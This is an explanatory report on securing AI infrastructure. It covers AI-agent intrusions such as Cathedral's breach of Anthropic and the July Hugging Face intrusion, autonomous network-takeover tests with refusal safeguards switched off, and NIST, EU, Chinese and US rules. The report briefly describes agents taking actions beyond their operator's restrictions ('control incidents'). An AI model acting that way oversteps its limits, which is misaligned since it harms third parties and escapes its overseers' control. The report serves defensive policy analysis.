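In October the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours, through flaws in third-party software. According to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages.

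Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of information from its IT, sales and personnel systems. It said that model weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were safe, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral maintained that it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

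If Anthropic's account is right, the segmentation between its office systems and its models held, but the case doesn't show how hard it would have been to cross from one to the other, and Cathedral may not have tried. The office systems were still worth protecting because messages and meeting notes can reveal who has access to the weights, which would help someone who wanted to deceive or bribe those people. An outside supplier's software runs partly beyond the customer's control, so the customer may have fewer logs to examine.

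In the other case, TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported the arrest on 9 October of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng. Network monitoring would be unlikely to detect a recorder that stores sound without connecting to anything, so finding one takes physical searches or a colleague who notices something odd.

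### How fast does a response have to be?

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from the institute's hardest network, which has stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

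GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), so money is not much of an obstacle, at least for a single attempt. Evron estimates that the Hugging Face intrusion, in which hundreds of agents worked for days, cost the attacker $100,000.

The conditions favoured the models in three ways. The institute had turned off the safeguards that would normally make them refuse such work. A setup error gave them extra access at the start. No security team was monitoring the systems, so the models didn't need to avoid detection, and nobody disconnected a machine or cancelled a stolen credential. The results therefore show how fast a capable model can work when nobody interferes, but not whether it would succeed against a team that responds.

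They do give that team a rough deadline. An intruder as fast as the best run that entered a network at six on a Friday evening would finish at 11:18 that night, almost 58 hours before staff returned at nine on Monday. Daily log reviews would probably be too late as well. The Hugging Face agents needed up to 13 hours to spread between clusters and Cathedral's took less than 12 to get in, so the laboratory figure isn't wildly different from those for real networks. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reacted to the tests by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

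OpenAI's two half-hour limits add up to an hour, about a fifth of the duration of the fastest run. That would be quick enough if the alert came early, but if the monitoring tool detected the intruder only in the fifth hour, the intruder would finish before the procedure was complete.

Some containment steps shouldn't wait for a person's approval. Software can cancel a token or disconnect one machine within seconds of a strong signal, such as the use of a decoy credential, and staff can reverse either step later. The disruption from a false alarm depends on the machine. An operator with several copies of an inference server can lose one for an hour without much trouble. Disconnecting a machine from a large training run may stop the whole run and lose the work since the last checkpoint, which justifies asking a person first if someone is available to answer.

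## What do standards and laws require, and what do they leave out?

OpenAI set its own half-hour limits for responding to alerts, which no US law required. Nearly all the detailed advice on securing AI infrastructure is voluntary. Laws mostly require developers to protect their models and report serious failures, but developers can decide how.

### NIST's draft for AI data centres

In July 2026 NIST published the draft by Guo and Tomlinson as Special Publication 800-239. The agency already had security guidelines for scientific supercomputers, so the draft compares those facilities with AI data centres to find where the guidelines fall short. Both have the same four zones, but the equipment and work in them differ. AI accelerators calculate with 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit numbers, while scientific work needs 32 or 64 bits. AI data centres increasingly run jobs in containers under Kubernetes,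 which brings the risk of container escapes. They also exchange more data with outsiders and hold models worth stealing, so staff have more to monitor.

Guo and Tomlinson describe 14 kinds of threat or challenge, including overload attacks, tampered firmware, silent data corruption and the links between sites. Their remedies fall into six groups:

- Log users' requests and the model's answers, and screen prompts, to catch anyone copying the model through queries.
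- Keep records of who used which version of the data and models, in a form that auditors can check.
- Verify every user, device and program at every request, even inside the network. This approach is called zero trust. Combine it with secure boot and confidential computing.
- Require a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into service.
- Design training jobs to survive failures, for example by recomputing only the part of a step that a broken machine lost.
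- Plan security, and the means of verifying it, from the start of construction.

These are principles more than requirements. They don't specify how soon to install a patch, how often to change an encryption key or which protocol to use between sites. None of the six groups covers Rowhammer, although Guo and Tomlinson list it as a threat. The text is also rough in places. For example, it states that the average time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018, but gives no unit.

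The draft leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel. NIST plans to cover them in a related project. Several of the listed threats fall in these areas, including corrupt insiders, tampered components and attacks on cooling.

*Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, explains that data centres aren't among the 16 sectors the US government has designated as critical infrastructure, so no single agency is responsible for their security. No federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres. Federal AI systems in commercial clouds have to meet physical security requirements, but most privately owned infrastructure doesn't. Data centres can be physically attacked, as when Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab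 Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026. American Security Project wants AI data centres made a seventeenth critical sector, with minimum standards for both physical and cyber security.

NIST lists Guo and Tomlinson's text as an initial public draft and took comments on it until 25 September. The final version could bind some companies without a new law. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that federal contractors already have to follow other NIST publications, such as the SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls. The firm adds that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared among operators, customers and model owners, but focuses more on what operators must do.

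#### Newer NIST documents

NIST's documents from this autumn refer to "super intelligence", or SI. President Trump ordered agencies in September to use that term instead of AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Despite the new name, the advice isn't limited to some future kind of system.

The most relevant of these documents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which has ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It advises developers to limit what AI agents can reach, rehearse their incident response, preserve evidence, check the containment before they let agents resume work, and notify the government.

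NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's restrictions. Prompt injection doesn't count, because an attacker gave the instruction. A control incident is defined by its source, the AI system, while a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which can be any computer system or information. The July intrusion would count as a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. An organisation that plans for only one kind may have nobody assigned to handling the other.

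NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, still needs revision for AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists this as future work, after a May meeting with more than 400 participants. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit those attacks, open for comment until 18 December. Another draft, the Cyber AI Profile, groups NIST's advice into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

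### What allied governments advise

Two international guides give more specific advice about data and model files. The NSA and its partners published the first, on data, in May 2025. They recommend that a supplier sign the original dataset, and that anyone who changes it later sign the new version. The signatures should use methods that resist quantum computers. The agencies also advise organisations to encrypt data with AES-256 and generally treat a model's output as being as sensitive as the data that went into it.

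NSA also urges customers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poisoning could honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only compromised data the supplier knows about.

The second guide covers the whole supply chain and comes from Australia and seven partner countries, which updated it in March 2026. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* is the copy published by New Zealand's cyber security centre. Its main measures are:

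- Require bills of materials for models and software.
- Store outside data on an isolated system and test it before moving it to internal systems.
- Use file formats that can't run code, and keep a register of approved model versions.
- Train several models on different data and investigate any whose answers differ markedly from the rest.
- Accept only signed drivers and firmware, and put management controls on a separate network.
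- Write security duties and audit rights into suppliers' contracts.

Unlike many short guides, this one states that a hash or signature can't reveal changes made before publication. Comparing several models could help detect those changes, but it is expensive, and the guide notes that it may not suit lower-risk uses. It could also fail if all the models were trained on data from the same poisoned source.

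Some of the measures conflict. The guide suggests pruning or fine-tuning a downloaded model to disrupt malware hidden in the weights, although this reduces performance somewhat. Changing the weights also invalidates the publisher's signature, so an organisation would have to verify the original first, then sign its own version.

The advice on hardware is less than a page long and is mostly to treat AI hardware like other hardware. That is sound for firmware and management networks, but it doesn't help with silent data corruption, which requires accelerator checks that ordinary computer security doesn't include.

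### Who the binding laws apply to

Some laws apply to a handful of model developers, while others apply to anyone who sells software or offers a chatbot.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Who checks | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
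| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | National authorities, with reports also going to the EU agency ENISA | Reporting since 11 September 2026, full duties from 11 December 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Use lawful data, and assess and register services that can influence public opinion | The Cyberspace Administration of China | Since August 2023 |
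| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency office and attorney general | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | The financial services department and attorney general | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | Independent auditors and the state | From the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |

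#### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 calls for developers to state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

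The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products such as network cards and commercial inference software. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, like the one in llama.cpp in November, doesn't trigger these deadlines, however severe it is.

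Volunteers who don't sell their software are largely exempt, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties. This spares small projects from requirements they could hardly meet. For much inference software, though, the duty then falls on companies that build products from it, and they may know the code less well than its developers do.

#### China

China's rules are unusually specific about training data. Under TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, providers must reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. People must also read at least 4,000 random items from the whole training set, and at least 96% of those items must pass. In 2025 China followed this with a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect that November.

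The sampling test is meant for banned content and would almost never find poison. If 250 of 155 million documents are poisoned, the chance that a sample of 4,000 includes even one is

4,000 × 250 / 155,000,000 ≈ 0.6%.

Even if it did, one bad item in 4,000 is far below the 4% that the test tolerates.

TC260-003 has more practical advice on infrastructure. Under it, providers should keep training and serving environments separate, audit the frameworks they use, and back up data and models. Other Chinese rules require makers of software and network equipment to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, even if no one has exploited them. Operators must report larger security incidents within hours.

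#### The United States

California, New York and Illinois regulate only the largest developers. The first two set the threshold at annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company with a powerful model is exempt from most of their requirements. California requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but it leaves the framework's quality mostly up to the developer.

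California's definition of a critical incident includes theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a developer's best model, the developer would therefore have no duty to report it under this law unless another part of the definition applied.

Fines under New York's law can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers.

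There is no federal counterpart. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment with the White House that includes internal controls, outside evaluation and an independent committee of each company's board. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the announcement included no means of enforcement.

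Courts may end up enforcing some duties. Duball also describes a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer-crime law and argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the models acted on their own. Such a lawsuit can compensate victims, but it starts only after the damage has occurred.

### RAND's five security levels

Laws that require "adequate" protection need a way to measure it. The research institute RAND proposed one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It rates a developer by the strongest attacker its defences could probably stop from stealing the weights.

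| Level | Attackers | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

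The scale lets people compare companies that use different defences. It doesn't measure data integrity, so a developer could score well for protecting its weights and still train them on poisoned data.

Leading developers appear to be around the middle of the scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a December 2026 Financial Times report on security reviews of the two companies. Two people familiar with the matter put both at or just below level 3, which isn't enough to stop skilled government hackers reliably. The sources are anonymous, but the rating fits what Anthropic said in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections aimed at most attackers, including organised criminals, but not at the most sophisticated state operations.

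RAND considered level 5 out of reach in 2024 and expected developers to need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since worked on possible designs. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for standards for high-security data centres, but the American Security Project found that they still didn't exist in June 2026. Guo and Tomlinson's draft is a first step, but it says little about the highest level beyond suggesting that some sites limit the speed of incoming and outgoing transfers. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should treat developers' security as its own responsibility and not as a private business decision. That seems reasonable for level 5, since few companies could fend off a billion-dollar operation on their own.

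AI is also making the scale harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a test network for $50, well within the budget RAND assumes for an amateur. Nobody was defending that network, so the test doesn't prove that amateurs can now steal from a level 3 developer. But a developer that keeps the same defences may fall a level as attackers' tools improve.

### Coverage by stage

The table compares the main documents. "None" means a document has no specific measure for that stage, although a general duty may still apply.

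| Stage | Guo and Tomlinson | NSA and NCSC-NZ | EU laws | Chinese rules | US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Threat described, no patching deadline | Scan, test and patch software | Report exploited flaws within 24 hours | Report flaws within two days | None |
| Data | Track it from arrival to the weights | Sign, isolate and test it | Poisoning named only in the rules for high-risk uses | Sample it and reject bad sources | None |
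| Model files | Control versions and approve releases | Use hashes, signatures and safe formats | Protect the model adequately | Back up models | Describe how unreleased weights are protected |
| Hardware errors | Screen chips and add redundant checks | None | None | None | None |
| Networks | Verify every request | Encrypt traffic and separate management networks | Protect physical infrastructure adequately | Separate training from serving | None |
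| Incident response | Monitor and log activity | Keep a response plan | Report serious incidents | Report larger incidents within hours | Report within 15 days or 72 hours |

Hardware errors get the least attention in standards and laws. Developers already have an incentive to deal with them because a corrupted run wastes money, so a law may be less necessary than for data or weights. But a customer who receives a slightly damaged model has no right to learn which checks the developer ran.

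The rules on reporting incidents are the most precise, probably because a deadline is easy to write and enforce. But the reports may come too late to help other victims, since an intruder that takes over a network in five hours could attack several more before a 72-hour report is due.

### Should audits be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that developers shouldn't judge their own security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, compares AI with nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, for which the government defines hazard levels and the safeguards for each. Under the proposal, NIST and other agencies would publish similar levels for AI within six months. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

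The strongest evidence for this is how little outsiders can see now. The public learned of OpenAI's and Anthropic's ratings from anonymous sources, and learned how outdated some accelerator clouds were only through tests by Nanos and colleagues. According to the American Security Project, physical intrusions at data centres rarely become public because nobody has to report them. An examiner inside the company could also hear from worried staff before an incident. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

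Opponents reply that fixed rules quickly become outdated. Guo and Tomlinson point out that a traditional audit records one moment, while an AI data centre's models and data change constantly, and they recommend automatic logging instead. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in June that extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness reasoning to AI. The agency presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems' security, for which an annual certificate would be a poor substitute.

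Audits can also reward paperwork. AI bills of materials can score points for fields, such as a serial number, that don't show whether a system is safe. In the TEE.fail experiment, Intel's checks gave the top rating to a server whose secret key the researchers had stolen. An auditor who only collected certificates from such checks would have passed the server. Compliance work also takes up security staff's time, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones.

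These objections apply more to checklists than to audits in general. An auditor could try to break in, plant a harmless altered file to see whether anyone notices, or set off an alert at night and time the response. Such tests stay useful when the software changes because they measure results rather than whether the company bought a particular product. They cost more than reviewing documents and need auditors as skilled as the attackers. The value of the Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, will depend largely on whether auditors get enough access to run these tests.
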